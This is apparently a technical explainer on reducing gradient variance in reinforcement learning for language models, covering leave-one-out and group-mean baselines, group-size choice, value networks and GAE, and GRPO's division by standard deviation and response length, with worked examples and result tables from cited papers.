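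Estimating the exact optimum takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient norm of every response. Ordinary backpropagation over a batch returns only the summed gradient, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighted average but implements it only in part. Measuring lengths takes no extra computation, but a length-weighted average over a group must leave out the response being updated. Otherwise the baseline depends on that response's reward and length, and the proof no longer applies.

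### Leave-one-out baselines

If the trainer samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, the other members of the group can supply the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses

$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j,\qquad \hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-b_i)\,s_i$$

where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the reward and score of response $i$. The estimate is unbiased because $b_i$ doesn't involve response $i$. Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct one has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each wrong one has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3.

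Ahmadian and colleagues took RLOO from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues and applied it to preference training. They compared it with RAFT, which also samples a group of responses to each prompt but trains only on the one with the highest reward, treating it as an example text. RLOO did better on every model and dataset they tried, which they attribute partly to its use of all the samples.

GRPO uses the mean of the whole group, $\bar r$, so each response's own reward enters its baseline. This looks like the dependence that broke the proof, but here it is harmless. Since $\bar r=\frac1G r_i+\frac{G-1}{G}b_i$,

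$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

In the group of four, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25, exactly three quarters of the RLOO values. Every sample's advantage shrinks by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$, so the whole gradient estimate does too, and a slightly larger step size compensates. Han and Hu conclude that Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, is practically the same algorithm as RLOO.

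The factor is harmless when all groups are the same size, because it scales every prompt's gradient equally. If a batch mixes group sizes, a group of two keeps half of its gradient and a group of 64 keeps 98%, so the trainer should use the leave-one-out form.

Another way to write the RLOO estimate is as an average over all pairs of responses in the group:

$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j)$$

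Each pair raises the log-probability of the response with the higher reward relative to the other, and pairs with equal rewards have no effect. Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic, and in 1948 Hoeffding showed how to split its variance into parts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, were the first to apply this to GRPO, and they proved that as the group grows, the error approaches that of an ideal estimator that uses each prompt's true mean reward.

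They also measured the gradient error on 500 arithmetic questions, using three increasingly capable versions of a model with half a billion parameters. Using no baseline gave the largest error at every group size from 4 to 64. As a baseline, the group mean was already close to the true mean reward with 8 responses, and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64. The paper also claims that the group mean is asymptotically the best baseline of its kind, but this assumes that the reward is uncorrelated with the squared score. The paper defends this assumption by pointing out that methods based on mean rewards work well in practice, but they could do so without being optimal.

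### How many responses per prompt

Larger groups give better baselines, but if the trainer can afford only a fixed number of responses per update, they also leave room for fewer prompts. For $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, Gong and colleagues give the exact mean squared error of the RLOO gradient:

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

Let $g(x)$ be the true gradient for prompt $x$ and $V(x)$ its mean reward. The constants are

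$$\begin{aligned}
c_1&=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g\|^2\\
c_2&=\mathbb{E}\,\|s\,(r-V(x))-g(x)\|^2\\
c_3&=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2\mid x]\,\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)\|^2
\end{aligned}$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. This part of the error falls only with more prompts, not with more responses to the same prompt. The constant $c_2$ measures the noise of individual responses, calculated as if the trainer knew the true mean reward. Its contribution to the error falls as the total number of responses grows.

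The $c_3$ term comes from estimating the mean reward from the other responses. An average of $G-1$ rewards has variance $\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)/(G-1)$, and this error enters the gradient estimate when the baseline is multiplied by the score. The extra $\|g(x)\|^2$ appears because any two responses in a group are part of each other's baselines, so their errors are correlated.

In the two-token example, $c_1$ is zero because there is only one prompt, while $c_2$ is 0.0576 and $c_3$ is 0.0162. With two responses, the variance with the baseline is 0.0369, slightly higher than the 0.0365 from averaging two samples without one. With four responses, the baseline reduces the variance from 0.0182 to 0.0158.

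Now fix the total number of responses at $N=BG$. Substituting $B=N/G$ turns the error into

$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big)$$

The derivative of the bracket with respect to $G$ is $c_1-c_3/(G-1)^2$, which is zero at

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

Neither $c_2$ nor the budget $N$ affects the best group size, so a developer who can generate twice as many responses should sample twice as many prompts.

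Gong and colleagues estimated the constants partway through training on several tasks. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, $c_3$ was 291 times $c_1$ and 0.92 times $c_2$. Setting $c_1=1$ gives $c_2\approx316$, $c_3\approx291$ and a best group size of $1+\sqrt{291}\approx18$. The bracket then has these values:

| $G$ | $c_1G$ | $c_2$ | $c_3/(G-1)$ | Total | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
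| 2 | 2 | 316 | 291 | 609 | 73% |
| 8 | 8 | 316 | 42 | 366 | 4% |
| 18 | 18 | 316 | 17 | 351 | 0% |
| 32 | 32 | 316 | 9 | 358 | 2% |
| 64 | 64 | 316 | 5 | 385 | 10% |
| 128 | 128 | 316 | 2 | 446 | 27% |

Most of the error comes from $c_2$, which changing the group size cannot reduce, so the total changes little between group sizes of 8 and 64. The excess over the minimum is $c_1(G-G^*)^2/(G-1)$, so it is safer to choose a group that is too large than one that is too small. Here, using 16 fewer responses than $G^*$ would add about 258 to the total, compared with about 8 for using 16 more.

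The ratio varied widely between tasks. It was about 7 for converting numbers between bases, which gives a best group size of 4. For DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems, it was 507, which gives a best group size of 24. These estimates use only the last four of the model's 28 layers, to save computation.

The ratio can also change during training, so Gong and colleagues periodically re-estimate it from a separate pilot sample and use the result to choose the next group size. Putting unbiased estimates of $c_1$ and $c_3$ into the formula can fail, because $c_1$ is small and a small pilot can give an estimate that is zero or negative. The formula then has no solution, and the trainer falls back on the largest group allowed. A simpler estimate, biased upwards, avoids this because it stays positive. They settled on a third rule, which adds a margin for uncertainty and minimises a cautious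 estimate of the error. On average, it came closer to the lowest achievable gradient error than both alternatives in 27 of 30 combinations of pilot sizes.

The gains in final accuracy were smaller. Gong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and three synthetic tasks, using 512 responses per update and five runs per setting. Average test accuracy was:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Adaptive |
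|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 62.6 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 64.4 |

The synthetic tasks account for most of the spread. On equation solving, accuracy fell from 55.3% with groups of 4 to 44.2% with groups of 64. On GSM8K, all six fixed sizes finished within 0.7 points of each other, even though the formula gives a much larger gradient error for groups of 2. Gradient error at one point in training evidently predicts the finished model's accuracy only loosely.

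In a single run per setting on DAPO-Math-17k, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2% with groups of 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. The three-point dip at 32 looks like chance, since the results on either side are similar, and it is much larger than the adaptive rule's 0.7-point lead over the best fixed size. The pilot samples took 7% to 10% of training time. Fixing the group size at 8 would have lost about a point on average in the first experiment and 1.5 points in this one.

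In the earlier paper, Zhou and colleagues gave a slightly different rule, $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, based on an upper bound on the error, and described the best group size as universal for a given model and dataset. On GSM8K, a group size of 32 was best at every checkpoint except the first, though most differences were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH dataset, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 responses and 128 for 4,096. The formula implies that the best size doesn't depend on the budget, but not that it stays constant during training, and Gong and colleagues found that the size chosen at the first update tended to be too large for later ones.

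### Baselines without a group

With 512 responses per update, groups of eight cover 64 prompts. Sampling one response per prompt would cover 512 prompts, but the baseline could not then be computed from other responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the traditional choice, a running average of all rewards so far. It takes little compute and keeps the gradient estimate unbiased if it excludes the current response. But it is the same for prompts the model nearly always solves and prompts it nearly always fails, so it removes little of the noise from differences in difficulty.

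ReMax (2023) generates a second, greedy response by always taking the most likely token, and uses its reward as the baseline (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). The prompt and the model determine the greedy response, so it is independent of the sampled one and the gradient remains unbiased. The baseline is specific to each prompt, but it requires generating and grading an extra response that the model is not trained on. The greedy reward can also be a poor estimate of the mean reward. In the two-token example, the greedy answer is wrong and earns 0, so subtracting its reward changes nothing.

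REINFORCE++ subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. Each response's own reward makes up only $1/B$ of that average, so including it again just rescales the gradient. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tried to make a baseline of this kind specific to each prompt. Before training, BASIS samples several responses to every prompt from the starting model to estimate its success rate. During training it adjusts these rates for the model's improvement. If the starting rate is $p$, the adjusted rate is

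$$\hat V=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

for rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, for example, a problem that began at 10% is now expected to succeed 45% of the time. The trainer chooses the $\beta$ that best fits the current batch. It then sets the baseline for prompt $i$ to

$$b_i=\hat V_i\;\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\hat V_j\,r_j/\hat\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}\hat V_j^2/\hat\sigma_j^2}$$

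where $\hat\sigma_j^2=\hat V_j(1-\hat V_j)$ is the estimated variance of reward $j$. The fraction compares the rewards of the other prompts with what their own estimates predicted. If the rest of the batch did 10% better than expected, the estimate for prompt $i$ also rises by 10%. Prompts with estimates very close to 0 or 1 get no baseline, because the formula becomes unstable there.

In a test on one partly trained model, these baselines had a 69% lower mean squared error than the REINFORCE++ average, and a lower error than the mean of eight responses to the same prompt. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three algorithms: GRPO, GPG (a variant that doesn't reweight old samples) and GSPO (a variant that uses one weight per response). Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, was:

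| Algorithm | Group of 8, 300 steps | No baseline, 300 steps | Batch average, 300 steps | BASIS, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

BASIS came close to the eight-response methods in about half the training time, not counting the time spent sampling responses beforehand. Its steps took about as long as theirs, so it saved time by running half as many. With GSPO, the plain batch average did better than BASIS but ran for twice as many steps.

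The column without a baseline shows how much noise can matter. The GRPO run without a baseline also scored 60.9% on five tests outside mathematics, below the untrained model's 68.2%. Under GSPO, however, dropping the baseline lowered scores by only a few points, so the size of the drop depends on the rest of the algorithm.

As tested, BASIS is not exactly unbiased. Each baseline leaves out its own prompt's reward, but the choice of $\beta$ uses every reward in the batch, so a response still slightly influences its own baseline. Gong, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the independence their theory requires, and suggest choosing $\beta$ from the previous batch instead.

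## Giving credit to single tokens

With a baseline that depends only on the prompt, REINFORCE still multiplies the score of every token in a response by the same number. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) points out that in a response of thousands of tokens, a decisive step gets the same credit as text that the preceding words had largely determined. The update makes a correct step less likely if the answer fails, and a mistake more likely if the answer happens to come out right. Working out which parts of a response earned its reward is called credit assignment.

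### A solution with one wrong step

Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the answer is correct only if all three are right. The model gets the first step right 80% of the time, the second 50% and the third 90%, so its success rate is 0.36. In one sampled solution the first step is right, the second is wrong, and the third follows correctly from the faulty second step. The reward is 0. With the mean reward as the baseline, all three steps get an advantage of −0.36.

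The chance of success, however, was 0.36 at the start, rose to 0.45 after the first step, and fell to 0 after the second, which contained the error. The third step left it at 0.

REINFORCE assigns this credit correctly only on average. After a correct first step, 45% of solutions succeed and give that step an advantage of 0.64, while the other 55% fail and give it −0.36. The average is 0.09, which equals the rise in the probability of success from 0.36 to 0.45. But the standard deviation is about 0.5, so it takes about 31 such samples to bring the standard error down to 0.09. The third step's credit is correct on average for a different reason. Once the error has happened, every continuation gets an advantage of −0.36, which pushes down the probability of the sampled tokens. Token scores average to zero given the prefix, so these reductions cancel over many samples, but in any one sample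 they are pure noise.

### What the response-level theorem leaves out

The theorem of He and colleagues covers hidden token rewards that add up to the response's grade, and it also guarantees only the average gradient. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO. With large groups, GRPO's single advantage per response gives the same token-level credit in expectation, up to a scaling factor for each prompt. In both cases, the variance can still be very large.

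For example, suppose a response has $T$ steps, each of which independently earns a point with probability 0.5, and the reward is the total. If one logit controls each step, the step's score is 0.5 when it earns its point and −0.5 when it doesn't. Multiplying this score by the step's own point minus 0.5 always gives 0.25, the exact gradient, with no variance at all. Multiplying it by the total reward minus its mean also gives 0.25 on average, but adds noise from the other $T-1$ steps. Summed over all steps,

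$$\text{variance}=\frac{T(T-1)}{16},\qquad \text{squared length of the true gradient}=\frac{T}{16}$$

The variance of a gradient estimate from one response is $T-1$ times the squared length of the gradient. With 100 steps, a trainer therefore needs to average 99 responses to make the two equal. A baseline that accounts for the points earned before each step halves that number.

He et al. acknowledge part of this problem. Their formula multiplies each token's score by the average reward over all continuations from that token, and REINFORCE replaces this average with the reward of a single continuation. They expect a separate baseline for each prefix to give smoother gradients than the single baseline in GRPO, ReMax or RLOO. Their proposed algorithm, TRePO, samples extra continuations from selected positions. The theorem doesn't show that using one number per response estimates the gradient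 efficiently.

### Value functions and bootstrapping

The value of a prefix is the expected reward over all the ways the policy might complete it:

$$V^\pi(x,y_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{<t}\big]$$

With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value at any point in a response is the chance of success from that point. A token's exact advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. PPO uses a second network, called a value network or critic, to predict these values. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual critic as a copy of the starting language model, or of the reward model, with an output layer that returns a single number.

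Training minimises the squared difference between the final reward and the prediction at each position. All prefixes of a failed response therefore get the same target, 0, even if some of them were promising. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is still the average reward over all responses that share the prefix. But a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

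Bootstrapping means using a predicted value in place of a reward that has not yet arrived. Let $V_t$ be the network's prediction just before token $t$, in a response of $T$ tokens with reward $r$ at the end. The prediction errors are

$$\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t\quad(t<T),\qquad \delta_T=r-V_T$$

Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, combines them:

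$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. (The original formula also has a discount rate, here set to 1.) At $\lambda=0$, only the immediate change in predicted value counts. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $r-V_t$, the final reward minus a baseline for that prefix. With exact values, the three steps of the failed solution get these advantages:

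| Step | Value before | Value after | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, right | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.36 | −0.135 | 0.09 |
| Second, wrong | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Third, after the error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exact baseline for each prefix removes the blame from the third step. The first step still gets a negative advantage at $\lambda=1$, because the advantage then depends on the actual outcome of this one solution. Lower values of $\lambda$ replace more of the outcome with predictions.

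### Baseline or replacement for the reward

Real value networks are inexact, and the effect of their errors depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, the prediction is only a baseline, and because it depends only on the prefix, its errors don't bias the gradient. When $\lambda<1$, predictions also replace part of the reward, and Schulman and colleagues find that this introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate.

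Suppose the network predicts 0.45 after the second step whether that step was right or wrong. At $\lambda=0$, the second step always has an advantage of 0, and no number of samples will teach the model to get it right. At $\lambda=1$, the average advantage has the correct value, which is 0.45 for a correct second step and −0.45 for a wrong one. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the step's average gradient is $\lambda$ times the correct one.

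In a real response, the prediction may not change until many tokens after an error. With a delay of $n$ tokens, the erroneous token gets $\lambda^n$ times its correct gradient, which is 8% for $\lambda=0.95$ and $n=50$. The reward is scaled down in a similar way, because it enters the expanded sum for $\hat A_t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. For a token 100 places from the end, this weight is 0.6% at $\lambda=0.95$, so the advantages of early tokens in a long response come almost entirely from the network's predictions.

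Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, because bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. They still found some bias worth accepting in their robot simulations.

### The result that changed practice

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether that trade also helps with language models. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarisation and dialogue, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, using reward models trained on preference data. In PPO runs with Llama, they set $\lambda$ to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell.

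PPO's limit on the size of an update, called clipping, affected fewer than 5% of loss terms on average, and removing it slightly improved training. With $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or probability ratio, PPO becomes plain policy gradient with a learned baseline for each prefix. GPT-4 then compared each method's responses with reference responses, giving these win rates in per cent:

| Method | Summarisation, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
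|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, although the win rates they list differ by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. REINFORCE with a running-average baseline did at least as well as plain policy gradient, so learning a baseline for each prefix had no visible benefit.

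Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates probability on a few tokens, so gradient estimates vary much less than when training starts from random parameters. Accepting bias to reduce variance therefore has little benefit.

The experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. In the Llama dialogue runs, average response length ranged from about 17 to 104 tokens across methods, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands. The rewards were graded scores from a learned model, not the right-or-wrong checks common in mathematics. PPO's responses were the shortest, less than half as long as those from plain policy gradient, so the 20-point gap may partly reflect a run that had settled on very short answers. Runs with low $\lambda$ test bootstrapping together with one particular value network, so they can't show what accurate value estimates would achieve.

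### Measuring values by sampling

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, PPO's value networks barely beat chance when ranking alternative next steps. They also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so an accurate value function would concentrate credit on the few steps that change it substantially.

Their method, VinePPO, drops the value network. The trainer feeds a partial solution back into the model, samples $K$ continuations and averages their rewards. A step's advantage is the average after it minus the average before it, and all tokens in the step share that advantage. The gradient is unbiased for any $K$, even 1, but with a small $K$ it can be noisier than if the trainer used the reward directly. For the correct first step in the example, sampling one continuation from each end of the step gives an advantage with variance 0.48, compared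 with 0.25 for the plain reward. Sampling ten from each end reduces the variance to 0.05.

The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, and changed only how PPO estimates values. VinePPO outperformed PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its updates were generally slower, but it reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Its advantage over PPO is good evidence that PPO's weakness on these tasks lay in its value estimates.

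The computation needed grows quickly with length, because a longer solution has more steps to sample from and each continuation is longer. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) calls it prohibitive for modern long reasoning tasks. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sampling only to evaluate value networks. They sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in each of about 5,100 responses, or 5.9 million in total.

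### Better credit for long tasks

Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary value network can fail badly. In one response, the model correctly derived $\sin^2x=0$, then claimed that $x=0$ was the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992, but the PPO value network predicted a rise of 0.036. Across many responses, it predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

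They redesigned the network using Bayes' rule. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the next token among continuations that eventually succeed, and $p_0$ its probability among those that fail. The token then changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}-\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}=\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

So the new network, TPPO, outputs an increment at each position, adds up the increments so far and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as before and needs no extra responses.

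Assigning credit is harder for agents, because they act over many turns, for example by searching the web. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single baseline works poorly for them. A successful search sharply raises the chance of a correct final answer and a failed one lowers it, so the success rate at the start soon stops being a good baseline. In extreme cases, the paper notes, it is worse than having no baseline. In the paper's experiments, reward collapsed suddenly in the GRPO runs, while PPO was stable but improved slowly.

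Their alternative, HPO, represents each step as a vector that reflects its meaning and gives a higher advantage to steps resembling those in successful attempts. It combines this with GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, accepting some bias to reduce variance.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to a value network and samples only one response per prompt. Its method, SAO, updates the value network twice for each policy update and keeps the value network's attention layers fixed. It also sets $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$ for a response of length $l$, so that in a long response the final reward keeps about half its weight even at the first token, instead of almost vanishing. SAO was used in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

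The table shows accuracy in per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues averaged it over seven question-answering benchmarks that require search. For HPO, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Test | Model size | GRPO | PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (TPPO) | 4 billion | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Mathematics (TPPO) | 8 billion | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
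| Search (HPO) | 3 billion | 34.7 | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Search (HPO) | 7 billion | 39.5 | 40.5 | 44.1 |
| AIME 2025 with Python (SAO) | 30 billion | 93.5 | – | 97.3 |
| Software repair, SWE-Bench Verified (SAO) | 30 billion | 27.0 | – | 29.8 |

Ordinary PPO did about as well as GRPO in the first four rows, so adding a value network alone helped little. TPPO's lead over PPO held at $\lambda$ settings of 1, 0.95 and 0. At $\lambda=1$ the value function is only a baseline, so the lead there can't come from less bootstrapping bias and more likely comes from lower variance. The new value network was still far from accurate. With the language model held fixed, it predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary network trained with the same loss.

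The SAO comparison is less direct. Both methods used SAO's rule for handling outdated samples, but the GRPO runs used eight responses to each of 16 prompts, while SAO used one response to each of 128, so wider coverage of prompts may account for some of the gain. Other comparisons by Hou and colleagues isolate the value network better. Replacing the network with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt lowered AIME accuracy from 97.3% to 79.8%. Training the network's attention layers as well lowered accuracy to 90.6%. After 400 updates, separate advantages for each token gave 89.8%, and the better of two versions with one advantage per turn gave 87.3%. These results all come from one 30-billion-parameter model, and Hou and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to smaller models or shorter tasks.

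A good baseline for the whole response can also compete with token-level credit. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) predict a prompt's expected reward from the language model's own internal activations, using a linear regression that takes almost no compute to train. Their method, POISE, samples two responses per prompt and uses the activations from each to set the other's baseline. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 49.3% for PPO with an ordinary token-level value network. The comparison doesn't show how POISE would perform against a design like TPPO.

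Choi and colleagues also tried predicting each response's baseline from its own activations. The activations contain more information than the prompt alone, but they depend on the tokens whose scores the baseline multiplies, which biases the gradient. Accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 47.5% for a baseline predicted without any information from the response.

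## Dividing by length or by spread

The original form of GRPO contains two divisions that don't appear in the derivation of the gradient. After subtracting the group's mean reward, the trainer divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then averages the loss over each response's tokens, which divides that response's contribution by its length:

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}\,s_i$$

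Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $T_i$ and $s_i$ are the length and score of response $i$. Unlike a valid baseline, a non-constant divisor generally changes the average gradient.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division by the standard deviation but replaces the division by response length with division by a total token count.

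| Method | Divisor for the reward | Divisor for length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group's standard deviation | each response's own length |
| DAPO | group's standard deviation | total number of tokens |
| Dr. GRPO | none | a constant |

### The objective behind the standard deviation

Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and one of eight responses is correct. The standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it raises the correct response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65 and changes each wrong one's from −0.125 to −0.38. If half the responses are correct, advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 become 1 and −1.

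In a very large group, the mean reward approaches the prompt's success rate $p$ and the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Neither then depends on any single response, so the divisor can move outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\;\to\;\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

(This leaves out the division by length.) By the chain rule, this is the gradient of a function $F(p)$ whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. To find $F$, substitute $p=\sin^2\varphi$. Then $dp=2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi\,d\varphi$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, so

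$$F(p)=\int\frac{dp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\int 2\,d\varphi=2\varphi=2\arcsin\sqrt p$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derive this result and contrast it with RLOO, whose objective is $p$ itself. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, but approximately the correct gradient for the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts.

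Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem, but they can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose an update raises one problem's success rate from 1% to 5% and lowers another's from 50% to 45%. The average success rate falls from 25.5% to 25%, while the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rises from 0.89 to 0.96.

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the weight that the arcsine objective gives to a small improvement in a prompt's success rate. Without the division, every prompt has a weight of 1. The last two columns show the average update to a single logit that controls success, as in the two-token example:

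| Success rate | Weight, large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Update without division | Update with division, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a group's update under GRPO is exactly $\sigma$ times the difference between the average scores of its correct and wrong responses. Without the division by $\sigma$, the factor is $\sigma^2$. Evenly split groups therefore tend to produce the largest updates in both cases, but by a smaller margin under GRPO. Only the rare response in a nearly decided group gets a larger advantage, so the warning in the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) that nearly decided prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones does not apply to the group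 as a whole.

The weights are also much less extreme in groups of ordinary size. As $p$ approaches zero, the weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. At such small $p$, most groups contain no correct response and contribute nothing, and nearly all the others contain exactly one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with a finite group, GRPO still performs gradient ascent on an increasing function of the success rate, though not exactly the arcsine.

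Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

### Reasons to keep or drop it

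A developer may want the extra weight on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick's simulation trained 6,000 artificial prompts for 150 steps. The quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Part of this difference may come from larger steps, since the standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. Each prompt also had its own logit and shared no parameters with the others, so progress on one could not harm another, whereas in a language model it can.

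Dividing by the spread also makes updates independent of the reward's scale, which is useful when a reward model's scores have no natural unit. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also defends the division as an adaptive step size matched to how sharply the objective curves for each prompt. Its analysis covers log-linear policies, whose logits are linear functions of fixed features, so it gives only indirect support for the practice in large networks.

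Removing the scale can also do harm. If a reward model gives half of a group 0.50 and the other half 0.51, dividing by the standard deviation turns this negligible difference into the same advantages as a clean split between right and wrong. The division also cancels weights that the developer sets on purpose. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this problem in its own method, which multiplies pass-or-fail rewards by a different factor for each prompt. The method has to omit the division to preserve these factors.

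The arcsine objective is also a poor match for a developer who cares only about hard problems, because it gives a success rate of 0.99 the same weight as 0.01. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to choose the weight directly by picking an objective $F(p)$ and multiplying the mean-centred advantages by an estimate of $F'(p)$. If the objective is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds, the weight is $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. With eight attempts, this is 7.5 at $p=0.01$, 0.06 at $p=0.5$ and practically zero at $p=0.99$. Estimating the weight from the same group adds some bias, but the developer knows which objective the trainer approximates.

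### Dividing by length

Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −0.5. The choice of divisor determines the penalty on each token:

| Divisor | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Total tokens in the two answers | −0.00045 | −0.00045 |
| A constant, here 3,000 | −0.00017 | −0.00017 |

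When the trainer divides by each answer's length, the long answer's per-token penalty is ten times smaller. The average update is the same as REINFORCE's with $(r-b)/T$ in place of $r-b$. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalized less, and shorter correct answers are rewarded more. These effects push length in opposite directions, so the formula alone doesn't predict whether the average response will grow.

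Dividing by length also means that subtracting a baseline can change the average gradient estimate, because the average of $s/T$, unlike that of $s$, is generally not zero when the length depends on the sampled tokens.

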